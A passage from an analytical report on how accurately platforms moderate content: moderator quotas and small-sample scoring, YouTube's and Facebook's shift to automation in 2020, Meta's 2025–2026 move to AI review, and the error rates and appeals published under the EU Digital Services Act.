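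Another moderator in the same investigation, originally from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge posts about the war there. The software flagged many ambiguous items, and he said this hurt his performance ratings and bonuses. If the scoring doesn't account for difficulty, a moderator with a hard queue will score lower than an equally good colleague with an easy one.

A single score also doesn't show which errors a moderator makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts in a queue break the rules. One moderator leaves up 50 of those 100 and makes no other mistakes. Another removes all 100, along with 50 of the 900 permitted posts. Both are 95% accurate, even though the first misses half of the violations. Moderators in Phoenix also lost points when they rightly removed a post but selected the wrong rule, so the site's score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of the posts had the wrong outcome.

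Companies could make these scores more informative by reporting wrongful removals and wrongful retentions separately. They could also have two or three experts judge each sampled post without seeing the moderator's decision. This would cost more per post, but it would show how often the experts disagree, and a company can't reasonably expect its moderators to agree with the experts more often than the experts agree with each other.

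### What a sample of 50 decisions can show

Chance has a large effect on a score based on 50 decisions. Suppose a company samples 50 decisions a week, as in Phoenix, and sets the pass mark at 98%, as in Tampa. A moderator then passes with no errors or one error in the sample. If she is right with probability p each time, independently of her other decisions, her chance of passing is:

p^50 + 50(1 − p)p^49

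A moderator who is right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of making no errors and a 20% chance of making exactly one, so she passes in 28% of weeks despite being below the standard. A moderator who is right 98% of the time meets the standard exactly but fails in 26% of weeks.

Combining ten weeks gives a sample of 500 decisions, with up to 10 errors allowed.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing on 50 decisions | Chance of passing on 500 decisions |
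|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 74% | 58% |
| 99% | 91% | 99% |

With the larger sample, the 95% moderator almost always fails and the 99% moderator almost never does. The 98% moderator will still often fail, whatever the sample size, because their true accuracy is right at the pass mark. An employer that wants to keep people who are 98% accurate should set the mark below 98%.

In London, according to Gebrekidan, moderators went onto a performance improvement plan after scoring below 90% at least three times in a row. If TikTok also used samples of 50, a moderator who is right 95% of the time would have about a 4% chance of scoring below 90% in any one sample, and about a 1 in 18,000 chance of doing so in three particular samples in a row. A company that acts on a single bad week will therefore punish many more people for bad luck than one that waits for three low scores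 in a row.

Small samples are also unlikely to reveal a shortcut. If a habit causes one extra error in every 100 decisions, a moderator who makes 1,500 decisions a week will make 15 extra errors a week. A sample of 50 decisions will contain none of them about 60% of the time. Posts that a moderator skips do not appear in a sample of her decisions, so the Indian moderator who avoided down-ranking could have had a perfect score.

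A moderator's speed is easy to measure exactly, so she knows how many items she has completed and how far she is from her quota. She can't tell whether spending an extra 20 seconds on a difficult post will improve her accuracy score, because the company will probably never check that post. When the quota conflicts with the accuracy target, she has good reason to favour speed.

### Evidence that speed causes errors

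The accounts of quotas are fairly consistent across countries and employers, and the Indian researchers saw some of the shortcuts themselves. This is good evidence that quotas can lead moderators to make particular mistakes, but it is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

The samples are small, and the interviewees were not chosen at random. Moderators in a dispute with their employer may be more willing to talk, and several of the reports come from unions or campaign groups that want to change the industry. Confidentiality agreements make the accounts hard to check, though they may also prevent workers with worse experiences from speaking. The companies' quoted replies are mostly about staff welfare and include no figures for errors at different speeds.

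*Engineered precarities* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, describes how companies measure moderators' speed and accuracy and may warn or remove them as a result. It is based on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations, but it also cites the Indian study, so it is not entirely independent confirmation.

Company documents would be stronger evidence. Tighanimine and colleagues helped moderators in Kenya and Nigeria use the EU's data protection law to obtain employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that their employers had never given them. The moderators could use this law because the companies' handling of personal data involved transfers to Europe. The researchers analysed documents from four cases, but these documents concern working conditions, not the quality of decisions. Moderators could try the same method to obtain their speed and accuracy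 records.

*I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied moderators' mental health and, in one comparison, set 19 moderators against 26 people who worked in technical support or data labelling. *Delete or not to Delete* examines how measuring time affects moderators and how much context they need. Its data come from coding 1,600 posts in an exercise that imitated moderation, so the results can't show how a bonus or the threat of dismissal affects someone's decisions.

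Comparing fast decisions with slow ones would not show whether extra time improves accuracy, even if a platform had complete records. Difficult posts take longer and probably lead to more errors, so slow decisions could look less accurate even if extra time helps. A better test would randomly assign some moderators a lower quota, give everyone similar posts, and have experts judge a large sample of those posts without knowing which group decided each one.

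More time may also help less than moderators expect. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters who spent the longest on each application were not clearly more accurate, though they had only a few facts to consider. Extra time might help a moderator more if she uses it to look up a rule or to read the rest of a conversation, when the software makes the conversation available.

### Fewer items per moderator, or more moderators

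Platforms can reasonably argue for some kind of speed target, because when moderators work slowly, harmful posts can spread for longer before anyone reviews them.

The figures in this example are invented. Software flags 30,000 posts a day, of which 3,000 break the rules, and every post stays up until a moderator removes it. A moderator can review 1,500 posts a day at 19 seconds each, or 750 at 38 seconds each. At 19 seconds, moderators catch 70% of the violations they review and wrongly remove 5% of the permitted posts. At 38 seconds, they catch 90% and wrongly remove 1%.

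| Staff and speed | Posts reviewed | Violations left up | Permitted posts removed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 moderators, fast | 30,000 | 900 | 1,350 | 2,250 |
| 20 moderators, slow | 15,000 | 1,650 | 135 | 1,785 |
| 40 moderators, slow | 30,000 | 300 | 270 | 570 |

With the same 20 people, slower review reduces total errors but leaves up almost twice as many violations. A platform that worries most about threats and abuse could justify faster review. Doubling the staff reduces both kinds of error but roughly doubles the cost of wages.

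The second row assumes that the reviewed posts are a random half of the queue. If the platform can order the queue so that the first half contains 80% of the violations, 20 slow moderators will leave up 840 violations and wrongly remove 126 permitted posts. Both numbers are lower than with fast review. A quota undermines this ordering if it leads moderators to pick out the easy posts first.

The result depends on how much accuracy improves with time, which only platforms could measure. Chatterjee and colleagues also want platforms to disclose how much they spend on moderators, including those employed by contractors. Spending figures would be more useful alongside the number of items each moderator reviews, because a platform can raise its budget and its quotas at the same time.

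## What happened when platforms cut human review

Interviews with moderators show how speed targets can cause mistakes. Periods when platforms lost or dismissed reviewers offer some evidence of how many mistakes platforms make with fewer moderators. When YouTube lost much of its review capacity in 2020, it removed almost twice as many videos as in the previous quarter, and reinstated half of those whose owners appealed. Meta has cut reviewers more recently and claims that its newer AI makes fewer mistakes than people, but this is harder to check because Meta also changed its rules and publishes little about how it compared the two.

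### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos and sends them to reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers clear millions of these videos every quarter because they break no rules. When the pandemic closed its moderation offices in March 2020, YouTube had two options. It could flag only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more violations online. Or it could let the software remove more videos by itself, knowing that some would be harmless.

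YouTube chose to accept lower accuracy in moderating violent extremism and child safety because it put viewers' safety first. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

YouTube also tried to limit the harm to people who posted videos. It put more staff on appeals, and when it removed a video without human review, it issued a strike (a formal penalty against a channel) only if it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

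The table's late 2019 figures come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), its 2020 figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and its figures for a later quarter from Google's *Transparency Report* as it stood in March 2025. The percentages are calculated from these totals.

| Quarter | Removed | Appealed | Reinstated | Appeals as share of removals | Reinstated as share of appeals | Reinstated as share of removals |
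|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 1.8% | 21.6% | 0.40% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 0.67% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 2.9% | 49.5% | 1.41% |
| Later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 5.1% | 15.0% | 0.76% |

The percentages are approximate because some reinstatements follow removals from an earlier quarter. Google also later corrected its appeal and reinstatement data for late 2019, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

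The size of the increase in removals also depends on the baseline. Removals in April–June 2020 were 87% higher than in the previous quarter, but only 27% higher than in the same months of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed in the 2020 quarter, but a reviewer may have checked some of them before YouTube took them down.

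### Why the two reinstatement rates differ

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the share of YouTube's removals that users appealed barely changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded, called the overturn rate, doubled. The share of all removals that YouTube reversed therefore roughly doubled too. Together, these increases are good evidence that YouTube was removing more videos that its rules allowed.

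The data from the later quarter are harder to interpret. Compared with early 2020, the overturn rate fell from 24.7% to 15.0%, but reinstatements rose from 0.67% to 0.76% of all removals because users appealed almost twice as large a share of them. YouTube might have been making fewer mistakes while more people with weak cases appealed, or it might have been making as many mistakes as before and rejecting more appeals.

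Neither rate measures how many removals were wrong. If every reinstatement in April–June 2020 was correct, at least 1.4% of removals were mistakes. Applying the overturn rate to all removals would give about 5.6 million mistakes, which is probably far too many because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Withholding strikes may also have reduced appeals, since creators had less reason to contest a removal that carried no penalty.

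Appeals were a weak substitute for the missing reviewers. From the first quarter to the second, video removals rose by 5.3 million and reinstatements by 120,000. If reviewers would have cleared even a fifth of the additional videos, about 1.06 million permitted videos were removed, and the additional reinstatements restored only 11% of them.

The overturn rate is also informative only if someone properly reconsiders the decision. Under Google's published procedure, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles each appeal. But PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reported that in November 2025 several creators questioned whether people read their appeals, because they had received rejections within minutes. A fast rejection doesn't prove that no person was involved. If software decided some appeals, though, a low overturn rate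 could mean only that two automated systems produced the same result.

### Why YouTube brought reviewers back

In September 2020, YouTube began bringing more reviewers back to work. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn’t be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*. A month earlier, YouTube had given another reason for using human reviewers, saying that it uses their decisions to train its software and correct it over time.

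A platform that dismisses its reviewers also loses that source of correction. The effect might not appear in the first quarter's figures, because the software has already learned from past decisions. It could appear later, when people use new slang or the platform changes a rule.

### The opposite choice at Facebook

Facebook also sent many moderators home, but its removals fell sharply in some categories. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reports that removals of suicide-related content dropped by 79% and those of child sexual abuse material by almost half. Facebook very likely left more violations online, because even if users posted somewhat less suicide-related content, they probably didn't post 79% less within a few months.

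Facebook's removals of alleged terrorist content were an exception to the decline, rising from 6.3 million to 8.7 million between the first and second quarters, according to EFF, a US digital rights group.

A platform with enough reviewers can let its software flag posts widely and have people decide which ones to remove. With fewer reviewers, it has to remove more of the uncertain posts automatically or leave more of them up. Whether wrongful removals or missed violations become more common depends on how confident the software must be before it removes a post without human review.

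Instagram's figures from the same months show why a low number of reinstatements can be misleading. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as alleged terrorist content, and users appealed about 8,100 of the removals. Instagram restored 690 posts, 500 of them after an appeal. In the second quarter, with no appeals recorded, it removed more than 380,000 posts and restored only 70. Restored posts fell from about 0.16% of removals to 0.02%, but that drop is not evidence that the removals had become more accurate.

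A platform can also find some of its own mistakes. Facebook restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it had removed as terrorist content in the second quarter, all without an appeal. That is about 6% of those removals, more than four times the share of videos that YouTube reinstated through appeals. EFF does not explain how Facebook found these mistakes, but counting only successful appeals can clearly miss many wrongful removals.

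### Meta's changes in 2025

Meta later criticised its own moderation for removing too much. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, The National News Desk's *Meta says its moderating too harshly* quoted Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as writing, "Our error rates are too high." According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every 10 of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes actions against large spam attacks.

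On 7 January 2025, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented a new Meta policy as a return to the company's roots in free expression. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, faulted the use of software to look for every kind of violation, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta would still search for illegal content and severe violations but rely more on users' reports for lesser ones.

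Meta also relaxed some of its rules. EFF supported Meta's plan to reduce mistakes and add staff to review appeals, but objected that the company was loosening its rules selectively, particularly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

Unlike YouTube in 2020, Meta was reducing automated enforcement. It switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence threshold for automatically removing posts, and in some cases added layers of review. It reported that the number of mistakes in the US halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) then put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

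The number of mistakes can fall without any improvement in accuracy. According to eMarketer, Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If 15% of removals were wrong in both periods, wrongful removals would have fallen by 54%, from 1.11 million to 510,000. These removals are global while Meta's claim covers the US, but the example shows how much of the improvement could come from removing less.

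A change in the rules also changes what counts as a mistake. If a platform starts to allow a certain insult, leaving it up is no longer an error, but removing it is. For this reason, SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights organisation, argues that Meta's figures from early 2025 probably do not reflect what was happening on its platforms.

Prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, remained mostly stable. On Facebook, however, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the second increase partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. These percentages are small, but an increase from 0.065% to 0.09% means that people saw almost 40% more violent and graphic content for the same amount of viewing.

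### The precision of Meta's removals

In December 2025, Meta began publishing a more useful measure, the precision of its removals (the share that were correct). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label samples of removed content to estimate this share, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements.

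This is better evidence than an overturn rate because it does not depend on who appeals. But the global figures show a smaller improvement than the US claims suggest. In December 2024, Meta thought 10–20% of its removals might be mistakes. By the third quarter of 2025, the share was just under 10% on Facebook and just under 13% on Instagram. Accuracy may have improved more in the US than elsewhere, or much of the reduction in US mistakes may have come from removing fewer posts.

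Precision doesn't measure the violations a platform leaves up, so a platform could raise it by removing only the most obvious ones. Meta also emphasises that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but that figure is low mainly because most posts break no rule and nobody considers removing them. The mistakes still affect many people. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's own totals for the quarter as more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together roughly 570,000 a day.

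Precision also leaves out disabled accounts, because it covers only removed content. A user who wrongly loses an account loses everything on it. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account removals on Meta's platforms in 2025, but it counts only the cases it learns of, so its total is a poor guide to how common wrongful suspensions were. In the second half of 2025, Meta's Oversight Board agreed to review how the company disables accounts, which it had never done before, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

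### Replacing contracted reviewers with AI

While Meta was changing its rules, it also began to cut contracted reviewers. In 2025 it ended a contract with Telus in Barcelona. The Spanish union CCOO said this affected 2,059 workers, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. Meta said the cut would not reduce its capacity to moderate content. The newspaper also reports Meta's claim that AI handled about 90% of the moderation workload, but that figure does not measure how well AI moderates.

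In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years as it introduced more advanced AI. These contractors have included the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

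Meta's announcement promised to deploy the new AI systems once it had seen them consistently outperform its current methods. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) left out this condition and reported Meta as saying that the systems "consistently perform better". Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* adds that the company first compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The condition is sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether Meta has met it without the test results for each type of violation and each language.

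TikTok relies heavily on automated decisions in the EU and has also cut moderation jobs in London. To learn what those reviewers had contributed, the company would have to compare errors before and after the cuts, using the same rules and the same kinds of posts.

### Whether newer models make fewer mistakes than people

Meta claims that in early tests its new models found 5,000 previously undetected scam attempts a day, and detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation while reducing errors by more than 60%, according to My Startup World's *Meta supercharges support and safety with new AI tools*. Meta had earlier reported that a large language model was better than its existing software and reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities.

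These results are plausible, and finding more scams would be a benefit. But a model that is better at detecting impersonation is not necessarily better at judging posts that quote a slur or document a war crime. Software can often detect an impersonator by comparing the account with the real one, while judging those posts may require knowledge of the surrounding conversation.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that AI moderation tools handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds. In HuffPost Greece's *Meta*, one employee describes trying to raise a problem with a moderation team and finding that the company had abolished the team.

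A Meta spokesperson replied that the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and catch 10% more violations. This is the most direct comparison of AI and human accuracy that Meta has given, and both it and the employees' account could be true. Suppose 90% of posts are in widely used languages and 10% in others, and human reviewers are equally accurate in both groups. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, it makes 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). The average would not show that moderation had become much worse for users in the second group.

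The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the AI makes. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision than the people it replaces but 15% more decisions, the total stays about the same. If it makes twice as many decisions, the total rises by 74%. Users would therefore not experience the change as a 13% improvement. More mistakes could still be acceptable, because some of the additional decisions would correct violations that nobody had reviewed before.

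How well AI compares with human moderators also depends on the moderators' working conditions. An AI that outperforms contracted moderators working to a quota might do worse than the same moderators with more time. Replacing them could still improve on current practice, but that improvement would not show that AI is better than careful human review.

Comparing published accuracy figures does not solve this problem. Facebook's 96% precision for automated moderation in its EU reporting looks better than the figure of more than 90% for all its removals worldwide, but the two cover different regions and possibly different periods. Software tends to get the clearest cases, so it could look more accurate than reviewers even if they would do equally well on the same posts. Meta is now using language models to take items out of review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule. That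 saves reviewers time but leaves them with harder cases, which could lower their measured accuracy further.

### Evidence from outside the company

Independent evidence on Meta's newer systems is limited. Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account removals in the first half of 2026, more than three times its total for all of 2025. The cases include accounts in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the US. The increase is consistent with the employees' warnings, but the group may also have received more reports as it became better known, and not every removal was a mistake. Meta said most of the removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

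The employees' accounts are also limited, because staff in shrinking teams see only the failures that reach them and have reason to worry about their own jobs. Still, they know the system from inside, and they told the Guardian that even people within the company often cannot tell why the system made a particular decision. One reason is that the language models work alongside older software, with thousands of constantly changing factors.

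The employees also said users now have fewer chances to appeal, although Meta says users can still appeal. If the employees are right, reinstatements could fall while mistakes increase, as may have happened at Instagram in 2020.

Software can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Meta disclosed that a bug very briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025. Doubling the previous quarter's average would mean about 570,000 additional mistakes a day. Human reviewers also have shared blind spots, and a manager's bad instruction can affect a whole site, but fatigue among a few hundred moderators is unlikely to double a global platform's errors overnight.

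### Sparing people from harmful material

Automation can also spare people from viewing graphic material, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. HuffPost Greece reports that former contracted moderators in Kenya, paid as little as $1.50 an hour, have described post-traumatic stress and other serious psychological harm from reviewing such material. If software can reliably recognise a video of an execution, there is little reason to make someone watch it. This is a strong argument for automating decisions on clear violations, even when the software is only about as accurate as a person.

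Reducing exposure to disturbing posts is a weaker argument for cutting reviewers in general. Meta wants to concentrate human expertise on the most sensitive and difficult decisions, so the remaining reviewers could spend a larger share of their day on disturbing posts. Whether they are better off depends on how many remain, how much time they have and how often they can do other work. A dismissed moderator no longer sees these posts but may lose access to psychological support.

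### Changes to the rules and the measurements

Meta says the move to AI does not change its written rules. That should make its figures from 2026 onwards easier to interpret than those from 2025, when it changed its rules and its enforcement together. However, Meta announced other changes in March 2026, including to its rules on groups that incite violence, so the effects of the move to AI still cannot be fully isolated.

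In the same month, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI to help estimate prevalence. Changes in measurement have already affected its prevalence figures. In late 2025, Meta attributed an apparent rise in adult nudity on Instagram to better training for reviewers, which had changed how they labelled the samples.

If Meta uses similar models to enforce its rules and to measure violations, both sets of models could miss the same posts. A threat in regional slang might then stay online without counting towards prevalence, and the published figure would improve as models replaced human reviewers. Meta could detect this by having people who know the language label some of the same samples without seeing the models' labels, and publishing both results.

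## Appeals and independent audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Outsiders cannot see the tests behind Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people. But in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish error rates, handle complaints, respond to outside dispute bodies and pay for yearly audits. These checks have led platforms to reverse millions of decisions, but they don't yet show how often any platform is wrong. Platforms measure errors in different ways, users choose which decisions to appeal, and outside reviewers often don't receive the content they are supposed to judge.

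### What the law requires

Five articles of the DSA concern review:

- Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed.
- Article 20 gives users a free way to complain to the platform for at least six months after a decision. It covers people whose posts the platform removed and people whose reports it rejected.
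- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.
- Article 37 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.
- Article 42 requires the same platforms to report their moderators and the accuracy of their software for each official EU language.

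The rule on human review applies to complaints, so a platform may still remove a post without anyone looking at it. Article 20, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires that complaint decisions be made under "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. It does not specify how closely the staff must look. A platform could let software draft an answer to every complaint and have an employee approve the drafts. That approval might be a formality, as it might have been for the hiring managers who rejected red-rated candidates at a glance.

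A company of Meta's size could have people read every complaint. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), EU users filed about 2.3 million complaints about removed posts and 3.8 million about closed accounts in the first half of 2025, or about 33,000 a day. Reviewing them would take 70 eight-hour shifts a day at one minute each, and about 350 at five minutes each. Meta reports a median time of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram, which could reflect either quick human decisions or automated ones.

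### What each platform counts as an error

For the first half of 2025, Meta's indicator of accuracy was the "automation overturn rate", the share of items its software acted on that Meta later restored. The rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%. This differs from the share of appeals that succeed because it also counts automated decisions that nobody appealed.

Meta calls its error rate an approximate indicator, and acknowledges that some restored items had not been removed by mistake and that some items removed by mistake are never restored. An error counts only if Meta reversed it within a month of the end of the reporting period. The company could therefore lower the rate by rejecting more appeals, without improving its software.

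Meta also published the rate for Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. It ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. All 24 rates are higher than the overall 4.1%, which also covers Instagram and may include closed accounts. Facebook automatically closed more than 105 million accounts in those six months, mostly for reasons such as being fake, and restored few of them after complaints. If the overall figure includes these accounts, an Italian user can learn very little from it about the risk of losing a legitimate post.

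In *Digital Services Act* (2025), TikTok reported that its automated moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues found that the reported accuracy for the second half was 91.8%. A new EU template took effect between the two reports, so the drop more likely reflects a change in definition than a sudden increase in mistakes.

Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It also reports that TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions in the previous six months were "confirmed as correct". If that share stayed the same, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.3 million items in the first half of 2026, or 13,000 a day.

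### Why the published error rates are not comparable

Under the new template, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real violations that the software flags). If all three come from the same set of test items, they also reveal what share of those items broke the rules:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The share of items that are real violations equals the software's errors per item divided by its errors per real violation. The second figure adds the violations it missed to the permitted items it wrongly flagged, both per real violation. For TikTok, this gives 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%.

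The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues compiled them for the second half of 2025. The last column shows the result of the formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of test items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% at most |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
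| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

Facebook seems to have measured its software on something like ordinary posts, almost none of which break the rules. TikTok's test items were nearly all violations. Most videos on TikTok are permitted, so these items probably came from videos that TikTok had already flagged or reviewed. In that case, violations that nobody had noticed would not count as missed, and the recall of 0.94 would overstate the share of violations the software finds. Facebook's much lower recall of 0.52 may come from a harder and more informative test.

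Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 0.90. The company may have averaged separate results from different countries, which can produce this kind of inconsistency.

Platforms break down their software's accuracy differently. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported it by country instead of by language, Pinterest gave neither breakdown, and X covered only seven languages. A figure for Belgium, which has three official languages, can't show whether the software handles Dutch worse than French.

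Platforms also differ in the kinds of action they take. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* ("A glossy picture of transparency") shows that 89% of YouTube's decisions removed content. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X mostly suspended users, while TikTok and Pinterest mostly limited who could see a post. Wrongly closing an account does more harm than wrongly showing a video to fewer people, but each counts as one error.

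Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Platforms' own reports and the EU's database are supposed to describe the same decisions, but their counts differ. TikTok's report lists 259 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its rules, while the database contains 169 million. For user content on YouTube, the count is about 30 million in the report and about 170,000 in the database. Trujillo and colleagues advise against drawing comparisons from these sources without further checks.

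### How many moderators work in each language

Meta has far more moderators for some languages than for others. Facebook and Instagram together reported 2,961 moderators for Spanish and 1,923 for Portuguese, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science.

The large moderator counts overstate the staff available to EU users. Trujillo and colleagues note that Meta's moderators for languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also review content from outside the EU, presumably including much of Latin America. A moderator who knows several languages can be counted once for each. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who were not tied to any language, without explaining what they do, and X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had in total.

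Reversal rates were not lower in languages with more moderators. Meta restored 20.6% of the Spanish posts its software had acted on and 6.4% of the Estonian ones. The software may work better in Estonian, Estonian users may complain less, or Meta's three Estonian-speaking moderators may find fewer of the software's mistakes. Staff numbers and restoration rates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

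TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in August 2026, according to Social Media Today. That was 64 more than six months earlier but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

These totals do not show how much time moderators have for each item. About 6.1 million of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026, or 6%, were not fully automated. That is roughly 13 removals per working day for each of its 3,738 moderators, although TikTok moderators elsewhere have described targets of hundreds of videos a day. The 3,738 moderators probably spend most of their time on items they leave up, on appeals and on other tasks. To calculate their workload, outsiders would need the number of items reviewed, including those left up.

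### Which complaints succeed on Facebook

Facebook restored about a third of the posts whose removal users challenged in the first half of 2025. The table shows the overall result and four of Meta's categories. The figures exclude advertisements, and the percentages are calculated from Meta's totals.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Share of complaints | Share of removals |
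|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 786,000 | 35% | 3.3% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 396,000 | 218,000 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 312,000 | 54,000 | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 22,800 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 41,400 | 38,700 | 94% | 2.5% |

Judging by the share of complaints that succeeded, Facebook's cybersecurity removals look disastrous and its hateful conduct removals look fairly sound. But Facebook restored the same share of all removals in both categories. Users challenged 21% of the hateful conduct removals and fewer than 3% of the cybersecurity ones, so the two overturn rates describe very different groups of decisions. (Some complaints and restorations also concern posts that Facebook removed before 2025.)

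Software made 94% of the nudity removals and only 15% of the bullying removals, and complaints about nudity removals were three times as likely to succeed as complaints about bullying removals. This is consistent with automated decisions containing more mistakes. The difference could equally arise because a second reviewer can easily recognise a permitted picture, while judging an insult is still a matter of interpretation on review.

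People who wanted Facebook to take something down succeeded much less often. They filed 1.94 million complaints about posts that Facebook had left up after a report, and Facebook removed the post in just under 10% of cases. Users often report posts that they merely dislike, so a lower success rate is unsurprising. The complaint data can't show how much of the gap is due to weak complaints rather than reluctance to remove posts.

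### Why appealed decisions are not a random sample

As with YouTube's figures, an overturn rate depends partly on who appeals. In this invented example, two platforms each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 500 (5%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Wrongful removals that users appeal | 250 (50%) | 300 (20%) |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 190 (2%) | 850 (10%) |
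| Overturn rate | 57% | 26% |

Platform B makes three times as many mistakes as platform A, but its overturn rate is less than half as high. Perhaps platform A requires a written explanation with each appeal, which discourages people with weak cases, while platform B offers an appeal button that users press without much thought. A platform could also change its overturn rate by moving the appeal button.

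Many things affect who appeals. A business that earns money from its account has more reason to complain than someone whose comment on a football match was removed. Some users do not appeal because they do not understand the notice or have given up on the platform. Others know that they broke a rule and appeal anyway because they lose nothing by trying.

The same caution applies to the EU-wide figures. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms over two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Those almost 50 million reversals are strong evidence that the right to complain is useful. The 30% rate does not mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong. The law also did not cause all of the reversals, because platforms such as YouTube were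 already hearing appeals before it applied to them.

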